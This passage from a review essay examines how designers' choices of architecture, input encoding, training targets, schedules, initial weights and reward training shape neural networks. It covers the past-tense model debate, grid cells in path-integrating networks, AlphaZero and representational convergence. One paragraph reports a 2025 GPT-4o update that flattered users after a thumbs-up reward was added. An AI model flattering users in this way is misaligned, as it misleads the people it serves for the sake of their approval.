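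The surviving connections of many hidden units formed small patches. When Redman and colleagues replaced the photographs with Gaussian images with the same averages and pairwise correlations, the patches didn't form. Deleting the same number of weights in a single step produced filters that were less clearly local, and deleting weights at random didn't produce local filters. The designer imposed the small number of connections, but the pruning rule depends only on the size of each weight, not on which pixel it comes from, so the patches must reflect the photographs.

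### What the constraints are needed for

None of these experiments shows that a network needs a connectivity constraint to perform its task. Undivided networks learned to recognise and locate shapes, and a fully connected layer can compute anything that a convolutional layer of the same size can. Some constraints were necessary to produce a particular kind of organisation under particular conditions. Bowers and Bullinaria's networks developed modules only with short connections and separated outputs. Fully connected networks needed pruning or a similar measure to develop local filters when trained on photographs, but not when trained on Ingrosso and Goldt's artificial images.

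The split between shape and position seems mainly to have made learning easier, since its advantage disappeared with a better-suited training objective. Convolution speeds up learning too, but it also improves performance on new images, so the network learns a different solution from the one a fully connected network would have reached.

In Béna and Goodman's networks with $Q$ around 0.4, each module could receive a lot of information about the other's digit, so calling one of them "the module for the first digit" would have described its input better than its function. A designer can check such a name by silencing the module. If the name is right, the network should no longer be able to identify the first digit but should still be able to identify the second.

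## Encodings, targets and training schedules

A designer can shape what a network learns without limiting its connections. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), connected every input unit to every output unit and gave each connection its own weight. But they also had to decide how to turn a verb into activations and when to show the network each verb. Their critics argued that these decisions explained much of the network's success.

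Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to reproduce three stages in how children learn the past tense. At first children use only a few common past tenses, most of them irregular, and usually get them right. Then they learn many regular verbs, add *-ed* to invented verbs such as *rick*, and begin to say *comed* or *camed* where they used to say *came*. Later the correct irregular forms return. The stages overlap, and a child may use *came* and *comed* in the same conversation.

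### Turning a verb into 460 features

The network receives the sound of a verb's root form and has to produce the sound of its past tense. It has 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden units, which gives 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. If an output unit is wrong, the learning rule raises the weight from each active input by 1 if the unit should have been on, and lowers it by 1 if the unit should have been off.

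A network like this can only link input features directly to output features, so the choice of features matters a great deal. Rumelhart and McClelland say the features had to provide "a convenient basis" for capturing the regularities of the past tense. They built the features in four steps.

They first split each word into overlapping triples, each made up of a sound and its two neighbours. With # for the edge of a word and A for the long vowel, *came* becomes #kA, kAm and Am#. Giving every triple its own unit would have been impractical, because 35 sounds make 42,875 triples even without the word edges. It would also have meant that what the network learned about one verb carried over only to verbs with exactly the same triples.

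They therefore described each sound by four features. For kAm these are:

| | Sound before (k) | Middle sound (A) | Sound after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | interrupted consonant | vowel | interrupted consonant |
| Subtype | stop | low | nasal |
| Place in the mouth | back | front | front |
| Voicing or length | voiceless | long | voiced |

Each unit stands for a combination of three features, one from each sound. There are 1,210 possible combinations, and Rumelhart and McClelland kept 460. They kept only combinations whose two outer features come from the same row of the table, except at the edges of a word. The triple kAm therefore turns on 16 units, one for each pairing of a middle feature with a row. One of them stands for "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant", a pattern that many other words also contain.

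Finally, they blurred the code by having each triple also turn on most of the units that matched its middle feature and one of its outer features. This helped the network generalise, but too much blurring would have made different verbs look alike. They tried different amounts and found that turning on each extra unit with a probability of 0.9 worked well.

The regular English past-tense ending is a *t* sound after most voiceless consonants (*looked*), a *d* sound after vowels and most voiced consonants (*moved*), and an extra syllable after *t* or *d* (*started*). The encoding marks both voicing and the end of the word. A network without hidden units can therefore learn much of this rule by strengthening connections from inputs for "voiceless sound at the end" to outputs for a final *t*. Training set those weights, but the designers had chosen features that made the rule easy to learn.

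### How the vocabulary produced the dip

Rumelhart and McClelland began with the ten most common verbs in their list and then added 410 less common ones all at once.

| Passes through the list | Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Share regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 11 to 200 | 420 | 336 | 84 | 80% |

To see what the network was producing, they scored candidate answers, such as *gave*, *give*, *gived* and *gaved*, by how many of the active output features each one accounted for. By the tenth pass, the correct forms of the common irregular verbs scored well above the alternatives. After the new verbs were added, regularised forms such as *gived* scored higher than the correct ones until about the thirtieth pass. The correct forms then slowly recovered.

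Rumelhart and McClelland explain the dip with a small network with eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so that 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception among the 18 possible patterns is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

They first trained the network on 2-5-8 and 1-4-7 alone. After 20 passes each output unit was right close to 90 per cent of the time, since nothing in two examples marks one as regular and the other as an exception. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. Eight of the nine patterns containing 7 now required a swap, so the connection from input 7 to output 8 grew stronger and the network started to make the swap in the exception as well. Because weights change only after errors, most of the remaining changes came from the exception once the network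 made few errors on the regular patterns. After 500 passes it nearly always got the exception right too.

The tendency to regularise therefore came from the large number of regular verbs. The schedule produced the early period of correct answers, without which there would have been no dip. If Rumelhart and McClelland had started with all 420 verbs, this network could not have mastered the irregular ones before regular verbs outnumbered them. They acknowledge that their schedule exaggerates how suddenly a child's vocabulary changes, but point out that the vocabulary does grow explosively at some stage. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, the model's best-known critics, answered in 1988 that in records of children's speech the share of regular verbs doesn't jump when the errors begin.

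The schedule doesn't explain why some irregular verbs were harder than others. The linguist Joan Bybee and the psychologist Dan Slobin had found that preschool children often leave verbs ending in *t* or *d* unchanged, as English does with *hit* and *cut*. The network came to do the same. Just after the new verbs arrived, it got about 90 of the 460 output features wrong for verbs like *hit*, and over 120 for irregular verbs that change their vowel.

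The network also regularised different kinds of vowel-changing verb in roughly the same order as children did, with verbs like *blow* the most affected. Bybee and Slobin had suggested that children have trouble recognising *blow* and *blew* as forms of the same verb. That can't explain the network's errors, because the network always received the two forms together. Rumelhart and McClelland instead attributed the errors to how few other verbs change in the same way.

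These results are better evidence for the model than the dip is, since nobody arranged the training to produce them. But Rumelhart and McClelland say it isn't clear which part of training corresponds to the children's age. They compared several periods, and the order of difficulty matched best in the earliest one.

### What the critics found in the encoding

In *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, Lachter and Bever (1988) argued that Rumelhart and McClelland's network succeeded because its designers had put linguistic structure into the encoding. They called these devices TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes". One is the emphasis on the edges of words, which matters because English marks the regular past tense at the end of a word. Word edges appear in 210 of the 1,210 possible feature combinations (17 per cent), but in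 200 of the 460 that the designers kept (43 per cent).

Rumelhart and McClelland give a different reason for the reduction. The full set would have represented each feature of each sound 16 times, and they wanted a network small enough for their computers. That may well have been their reason, but designers can impose an effect without intending to. The sound features also came from earlier work. The University of Edinburgh's *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012) traces their use to Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle, linguists who explained pronunciation by explicit rules.

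Pinker and Prince objected that the encoding also left out things that speakers know. *Ring* and *wring* sound the same but have the past tenses *rang* and *wrung*, and a network that receives only sounds can't tell them apart. They also argued that the network could learn to reverse the sounds of every word as easily as to copy them, because it links every input feature to every output feature. No human language forms the past tense by reversing a word's sounds. When Rumelhart and McClelland tested the network on regular verbs it hadn't seen, it got about a third wrong, and one of its answers for *mail* was *membled*.

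Lachter and Bever's complaint is compatible with Pinker and Prince's, because the encoding contained a lot of knowledge about sounds but none about words, stems or suffixes. A person who doesn't know the past tense of *mail* can keep the stem and add an ending, but the network had to rebuild the whole word from its features and could get any part of it wrong.

Neither complaint shows that a network can't learn the past tense. In *Harnad's questions, longer version*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince say they never claimed that it couldn't. They wanted to know whether people learn it this way. In a letter, Prince and Pinker (1988) argue that their opponents face a dilemma. If they defend this particular kind of network, its predictions explain some facts about language but not others. If they fall back on networks in general, they are defending devices that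 could implement almost anything, so the explanation has to mention the rules a given network implements.

Rumelhart and McClelland can accept much of this criticism, because they had described the encoding openly and claimed only that it was sufficient for the 500 or so verbs they used. The criticism refutes the stronger claim that the network discovered the structure of the past tense from sounds alone, but because all the weights started at zero, it doesn't refute their main point, that behaviour can follow a rule that isn't written anywhere in the network.

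### Past-tense models without these devices

Later connectionists trained new networks without the disputed choices. In 1991 Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach replaced the triples with a row of slots for consonants and vowels, and added hidden units. They still had to decide which sounds in different verbs went into the same slot.

In the same year, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman examined the training schedule by training networks with hidden units on an unchanging vocabulary of artificial verbs. The networks still went through periods of getting individual verbs wrong after getting them right, because weight changes for one verb disturbed others. In 1993 they let the vocabulary grow gradually from a small start and again found such errors. Performance can therefore dip without a sudden influx of regular verbs. However, Plunkett and Marchman gave the suffix its own output units, separate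 from those for the sounds of the stem, so their networks didn't have to learn that an English past tense consists of a stem and an ending.

McClelland and Patterson returned the argument to human behaviour in 2002. If people form regular past tenses by applying a rule to anything they recognise as a verb, they should acquire the rule suddenly and apply it regardless of the verb's sound or meaning. A connectionist network should acquire the pattern gradually and be sensitive to both sound and meaning. McClelland and Patterson report that the observations match the predictions for the network on all these points. This supports connectionist models in general over one kind of rule, but it does not support any particular encoding.

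Twenty-five years later, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) write that it isn't clear who "won" the debate. They think its lasting effect was to draw attention to the statistical structure of language and its role in learning. The verb lists contained that structure whichever encoding the modellers used.

### Networks that track their own position

A more recent dispute concerns the targets, the outputs a network is trained to produce. It began with an attempt to explain grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex of rodents and other mammals. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal is at any of a set of places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift.

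Animals can keep track of where they are by adding up their own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Grid cells seem to be involved, since mice with disrupted grid cells do worse at it. Several groups therefore trained recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network at the next time step, to estimate their position from their speed and direction. Some of the hidden units developed hexagonal patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues claim in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) that networks trained in this way develop hexagonal grid cells if their activity can't be negative.

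Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), asked how often this happens. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, activation function, objective, seed and other choices. They also varied how the networks had to report their position. Some gave two coordinates, while others had many output units, each responding most strongly at its own place in the room. Modellers often call these units place cells, after neurons in the nearby hippocampus that fire at particular places.

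Most of the networks estimated position to within 10 centimetres, but few had grid patterns, even though a single hidden unit above the threshold was enough for a network to count. Schaeffer and colleagues say "few" without giving an overall percentage, which would be hard to interpret anyway because they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. The share would probably have been lower in a wider search.

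The choice of target was decisive. Grids didn't appear when the network had to give coordinates, or when each output unit had a simple bell-shaped (Gaussian) response. They appeared when each output unit had a peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and only for particular versions of that shape. One such shape is a narrow Gaussian minus a wide one:

$$f(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

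Here $d$ is the distance from the unit's preferred place, the $\alpha$s are the heights of the two bumps and the $\sigma$s are their widths. The earlier papers had described a target with bumps of equal height. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the papers' code instead used a difference of softmaxes, each of which rescales a set of activities so that they add up to 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues used bumps of equal height, they got no grids.

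A theory from Sorscher's group helps to explain why the heights matter. If $r$ is the activity of a hidden unit at every position in the room, training changes it approximately according to

$$\dot r = -\lambda r + \Sigma r$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the correlations between the target outputs at each pair of positions, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The pattern that $\Sigma$ amplifies most grows fastest. Suppose the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one and the output units cover a large floor evenly. Up to a common factor, the amplification is then as follows.

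| Target | Activity that is the same everywhere | Waves 6.5 narrow widths long |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow Gaussian only | 1 | 0.4 |
| Difference, equal heights | 9 | 0 |
| Difference, narrow bump four times as tall | 0 | 3.6 |

Only the last target favours a repeating pattern. A difference of softmaxes comes close to that target, because a bump that is twice as wide covers four times the area and so needs a quarter of the height to have the same total. Waves of a single wavelength can combine into stripes, squares or hexagons, and the constraint that activity cannot be negative favours hexagons. If the designer doubles both widths, the favoured wavelength doubles. In the trained networks, the grid spacing did increase with the target's width, so the designer's setting determined the spacing.

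Real networks needed more specific conditions than the theory predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks on differences of Gaussians in the range where the theory allows grids. Only one did better than the networks trained on softmaxes. Its narrow Gaussian was 3.57 times as tall as its wide one. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed.

They also made the targets more like real place cells, which respond over areas of different sizes and often in several places. The networks still tracked position accurately but no longer developed grids. Learning path integration was therefore not enough to produce grids. The targets that did produce them already contained the grid's wavelength, much as the past-tense encoding already contained the distinctions that the regular ending depends on.

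### The reply, and where the dispute stands

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues assessed these simulations against their earlier theory, which requires both non-negative activity and targets with an inhibitory surround. Networks with coordinates or plain Gaussians as targets therefore don't contradict it, and the number of failures is weak evidence against it if most of them fall outside those conditions. This is a fair reply to the charge of fragility, but it doesn't justify the choice of target, and it makes a short claim such as "path integration produces grid cells" hard to defend.

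In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the critics repeat their claim that networks trained to path integrate almost always succeed but almost never develop grid cells unless researchers insert them by other means.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), who have their own grid-cell model, review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They don't think sensitivity to settings rules these models out, since the brain could use the settings that work. They are more troubled by the targets, because plain Gaussians fit real place cells better than shapes with an inhibitory surround do, and there is no evidence that the brain links place cells and grid cells in the way these networks require.

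However, path integration does seem to help align the hexagonal lattices. Models that only encode position, using the same targets or a similar objective, can produce hexagonal patterns, but their lattices fall into two groups with orientations about 30 degrees apart. When the model also has to path integrate, all the lattices have the same orientation, as they do in a real module.

This makes sense because the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another. If the animal takes a step north, the cell whose lattice lies one step further north should fire next, wherever the animal started. As a code for position alone, this is inefficient, since places one lattice period apart produce the same activity in every cell of the module.

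Dorrell and Whittington also compare objectives. A linear objective keeps rewarding the network for separating places that it already distinguishes well, while a non-linear one stops rewarding this once their codes are far enough apart. With few neurons, the best codes they found were:

| | Position only | Position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear objective | place cells | one module of grid cells |
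| Non-linear objective | cells that fire at several scattered places | several modules of grid cells |

Animals have several modules, so only the combination in the bottom right corner matches them. When the network had more neurons than places to distinguish, all four combinations produced place cells. Grid cells therefore depend jointly on the task, the objective and a shortage of neurons.

Schaeffer and other colleagues have since replaced the disputed targets with a combination of objectives and trained networks that develop several modules. The designer still chooses the objectives, but they describe general properties of a good code rather than the shape of the outputs.

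The review finds broad agreement that grid cells provide an accurate code for position that supports path integration under biological limits, but no model that accounts for everything. Many brains also contain cells that respond to a combination of grid position and direction of movement, and these seem to update the brain's estimate of position. No one has reported a trained network that uses such cells. In the standard recurrent networks, units with striped patterns appear to update the estimate instead, and researchers found that these networks could path integrate without their grid cells. If the striped units do this, the grid cells in these networks serve to produce the targets, and the resemblance to the brain doesn't extend to how the networks track position.

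### Starting small

The order of the training data caused the past-tense network to make a childlike mistake. Jeffrey Elman argued in 1993 that the order could also determine whether a network learned at all. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. Some sentences had relative clauses, as in "boys who chase the dog run". To predict *run* and not *runs*, the network has to retain the information that *boys* was plural across the words in between.

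When Elman trained the network on the whole language from the beginning, it failed to learn it. It succeeded when he started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the whole language from the start if he limited its memory at first, by wiping the feedback every few words, and then lengthened the interval. Elman suggested that children might likewise benefit from a limited memory when they begin to learn a language.

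Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to confirm this in 1999. In their simulations, similar networks learned from the full range of sentences without starting small. When they made the languages more like English by adding restrictions based on meaning, such as which nouns can go with which verbs, starting small made learning worse. Such restrictions make it more useful for a network to retain the subject through a relative clause, because the subject then helps to predict which verb will follow as well as whether it is singular or plural.

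One explanation they considered for Elman's failures was that his initial weights were too small. A recurrent network retains information about earlier words only through its feedback connections. Suppose a hidden unit's activity differs by 0.1 after two different sentences, and this unit feeds a logistic unit whose activity is near 0.5, where the slope is 0.25. With a weight of 1, the difference one step later is about 0.025. With a weight of 0.001, it is about 0.000025, which is so small that training can barely use it.

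If this explanation is right, starting small compensated for a poor choice of initial weights, and Elman's result does little to explain why children learn language as well as they do. His comparison was sound, because the two schedules differed only in the order of the data or the length of the memory. But he made it with only one setting for the initial weights, which nobody had thought of as part of the theory.

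## Design choices in large present-day networks

The connectionists' networks were small, and their designers helped them with well-chosen features and training schedules. Many researchers now expect more data and computing power to make such help unnecessary. The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions.

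Sutton finds the same pattern throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, and this helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs because computing has become much cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

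He concludes that designers should build in only general methods such as search and learning, and leave the program to discover things like space, objects and symmetry. But he grants that designers still impose some structure, such as convolution and certain invariances in vision networks. His evidence is a short history of four fields that doesn't count the times when more computing power failed to help, so it supports a trend better than a law.

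### What AlphaZero started with

Fourteen months earlier, the psychologist Gary Marcus had examined what looked like the best case for learning from nothing. The AI company DeepMind had reported in 2017 that its program AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing against itself, without human games, starting from a blank slate. AlphaZero then did the same for Go, chess and shogi. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, lists what DeepMind had supplied:

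- the rules and the layout of the board
- Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on how they turn out
- convolutional layers, which let the network recognise a pattern of stones anywhere on the board
- for AlphaGo Zero, a procedure that exploits the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board

DeepMind left the last item out for chess, where rotating the board changes the position. Marcus points out that people who knew the games presumably made that decision. He also compares these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He guesses that DeepMind tried that system on Go and that it failed. The systems differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

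Marcus expected that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than a program for either alone. DeepMind's MuZero, presented in 2019, counts against this. It kept AlphaZero's tree search but learned its own model of how each game proceeds. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and played Atari well, though DeepMind trained it separately for each game.

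Much of the disagreement is about whether to classify AlphaZero's search as a general method, as Sutton does, or as innate machinery, as Marcus does. AlphaZero fits Sutton's prediction that knowledge of good Go moves would become unnecessary, but it also supports Marcus's point that a good deal of built-in structure remained after DeepMind removed that knowledge.

### What the designers of a transformer still fix

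A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Designers usually make the list with a program that starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often. This encoding affects what the network can easily learn. If it cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 then stands for 1,230 in one number and 12,300 in the other. Cutting from the right avoids this, because the last token always contains the hundreds, tens and units.

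Attention is the rule for combining information from different tokens. At each position $i$ the network computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output is a weighted average of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, and so determines which tokens influence which. But the designer decides that every position shares the same weights and that later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. Sharing weights restricts the network severely. For 1,000 tokens with 1,000 numbers each, a layer connecting every input number to every output number would have a trillion weights. An attention layer, including the matrix that mixes its outputs, has about four million.

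The attention formula ignores word order. A single attention layer would compute the same output at the full stop after "dog bites man" as at the one after "man bites dog". Designers therefore add position information. One common method rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, but not on where in the text they occur.

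Designers also choose the depth and width, which the number of weights alone doesn't determine. With the usual proportions, a transformer with $L$ layers of width $d$ has about $12Ld^2$ weights, not counting the vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives about 174 billion weights. A network with 24 layers of twice the width would have the same number, but could perform only a quarter as many sequential steps before producing each token.

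Finally, designers usually train the network to predict the next token. None of these choices is specific to grammar or arithmetic, so they are general in Sutton's sense, and far more general than the past-tense features.

Vision provides a more direct test of whether scale can replace structure. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, which lacks most of convolution's assumptions about neighbouring pixels. Trained on the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. When they pretrained it on 300 million pictures, it did better than those networks. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found that convolutional networks did about as well as vision transformers given similar computing power. Convolution was unnecessary at that scale, but it did not limit the networks' performance,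 contrary to what Sutton's pattern would suggest.

### Choices that moved into data and rewards

Designers now make many of their most specific choices about the training data rather than the architecture. They remove duplicate pages, filter out pages that a classifier rates as poor, and set the proportions of code, mathematics and different languages. In DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark, entrants use a fixed architecture and training procedure and compete only on how they select the data.

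A network trained to predict text will continue a rude or false passage as readily as a good one. To change this, developers collect human preference ratings. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If the original model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best possible result is

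$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model gives a blunt answer 90 per cent of the time and a polite one 10 per cent, and the polite answer scores one point more. The polite answer rises to 45 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 94 per cent with $\beta = 0.2$. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of $\beta$ determines whether the model is usually polite.

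In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. This explanation is plausible, but the update also changed other things, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the added reward.

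Some developers write down the behaviour they want. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers according to written principles, and a model also takes over choosing between answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which is much longer than the earlier list of principles. If a model acquires a trait because its developers described it in such a document, they have imposed that trait, even though nobody decided which weights would produce it.

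The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to specify much less when it trained R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. It took a language model already trained on text and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. The model began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps. DeepSeek had not asked for this checking, so it was arguably self-organised, but the original training text must have contained many examples of people checking their work. R1-Zero also mixed languages, which made its reasoning hard to read. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language. It said the language reward slightly lowered performance.

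### A bias placed in the initial weights

Developers change many things at once, so their accounts rarely isolate the effect of one choice. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, isolated the effect of the initial weights by comparing networks with the same architecture and the same procedure for learning a language.

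Some researchers wanted to give a network the prior of a Bayesian learner, meaning the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. They based this prior on a program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program's prior favours languages with short definitions.

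McCoy and Griffiths drew languages at random from a prior of this kind. They used them to train an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. In each of 25,000 episodes, a copy of the network learned one language from a sample of strings. The procedure then adjusted the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. The method worked less well with transformers.

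On 56 test languages, a network with random initial weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program to reach the same score. The specially prepared network performed nearly as well as the program.

The prepared network's advantage on English was smaller. In the 2023 preprint, McCoy and Griffiths trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. The prepared network had a perplexity of 19.67 and the standard one 19.75, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing among at each step. With only 64 hidden units and 1/32 of the data, the scores were 51.2 and 57.4. A larger gap is expected here, because an inductive bias matters most when the data leave more open. The prepared network also generally handled deeply nested phrases better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".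 The formal languages had often involved this kind of repetition.

The initial weights clearly made a difference, but it is less clear that they contained a preference for simplicity. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) prepared some networks on mostly simple languages and others on mostly complex ones, and found no real difference in how well the two groups learned afterwards. Preparing a network on a single suitable language worked as well as using 5,000. One such language consists of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's and then the same number of c's, so a network has to count to learn it.

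Goodale and colleagues suggest that the preparation gives the network a counter it can reuse. GRUs, a related type of network that can't count in the same way, gained nothing from the preparation, which supports this explanation. But the researchers did not look inside the networks for a counter.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) criticises how McCoy and Griffiths measured success. Their score covers only the 25 most frequent strings in a language. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, each string is two-thirds as likely as the one before, so the first 25 account for 99.996 per cent of the total probability. A network can therefore get a perfect score without being tested on a long string.

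Well and colleagues trained one of the published networks on 1,000 strings with up to 16 A's. It got a perfect score but could tell where a string should end only up to 38 A's. That is more than twice as many as in any training string, so the network had done more than memorise, but it hadn't learned the rule for strings of any length, as the Bayesian program had. The result also depended on when training stopped, because the network's predictions for new strings often got worse when Well and colleagues trained it for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had.

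### Whether large networks converge

If networks with different designs develop the same feature, the feature probably comes from the data or the task rather than from any one designer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that such convergence is happening on a large scale. They think that as networks become more capable, their representations of the world grow more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality.

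To compare networks A and B, they give both the same $n$ items. For each item they find the $k$ others with the most similar activity in each network, called its nearest neighbours, and calculate the average share that the two networks have in common:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured the share of each item's nearest neighbours that the two kinds of model had in common. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the share reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is still well above the share for unrelated networks, which would be about 0.01 if 10 neighbours were compared for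 each of 1,000 items.

Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect convergence. One is that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations can serve them all. They also show mathematically that certain networks, trained to tell which observations occur close together, would learn the same similarities from pictures as from text. For this proof, they assume that each observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. They accept that real pictures and captions don't, and found that more detailed captions produced a better match between the representations of pictures and text.

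Some measures of similarity rise just because networks get bigger. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers using the similarities between all pairs of items in each layer. If two layers of $p$ units contain unrelated random activity, their CKA on $n$ items is roughly $p/(n+p)$. With 1,000 items, this is 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,000. Bigger networks also tend to have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best-matching pair of layers has more chances to find a high score.

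In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by comparing each score with those from randomly permuted data. The growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared, while the overlap of neighbours continued to grow. On this evidence, larger models become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the method used to correct the maximum over layers could itself have removed the trend in CKA, so the question remains open. They also classify neighbour overlap as one of the weaker criteria of agreement.

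*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remained after training to shared architecture and data. The two numbers don't quite establish this, because trained models may be alike in different ways from untrained ones. But they show that a high CKA between trained transformers is not by itself evidence that the models learned the same thing.

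How much a common feature reveals depends on what else the networks have in common.

| The networks share | Possible sources of a common feature |
|---|---|
| Data and architecture | task, data or architecture |
| Data only | task or data |
| Architecture only | task or architecture |
| Neither | task, or the world that both datasets describe |

Most large language models belong in the first row because they are transformers trained to predict the next token of heavily overlapping web text. If they all associate two ideas, the cause may be a fact about the world, a habit of people who write web pages, or something in the architecture. Comparing language models with vision models comes closer to the last row, but many vision models are now transformers too, and people chose both what to photograph and what to write about.

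*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models might come to share a statistical model of their observations, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The claim about a shared statistical model is easier to test. Researchers could train one architecture on collections of text that don't overlap, and different architectures on the same collection, and see which features the networks share in both cases.

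The available architectures are not a random sample of possible designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like people, and that designs succeed partly because they suit existing computer hardware. Developers may have abandoned networks that represented the world differently before anyone could compare them.

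## Explaining a network by how it was trained

Networks trained in similar ways on similar data often turn out alike, so the way a network was trained may partly explain it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that training is the best place to look for an explanation. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them, but nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

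Lillicrap and Kording accept McCloskey's complaint that modellers don't know how their trained networks work, and try to understand the networks through their architecture, objective and learning rule. They urge neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

### What "compact" means

Their argument depends on the idea that people can understand only what has a compact description. The code that trains the network has one, but they think the trained weights may not.

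The code is short partly because it leaves out the data. The same 100 lines can train a network to recognise birds or cars, depending on the pictures it is given, so the code alone can't explain why a network recognises birds. The code, data and seed together are enough to reproduce the weights, but they aren't a compact description of the network. The ImageNet training pictures take up well over 100 gigabytes, while AlexNet's weights take up about a quarter of a gigabyte. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can take in the data as a whole, and hope instead to understand the principles by which a network turns data into weights.

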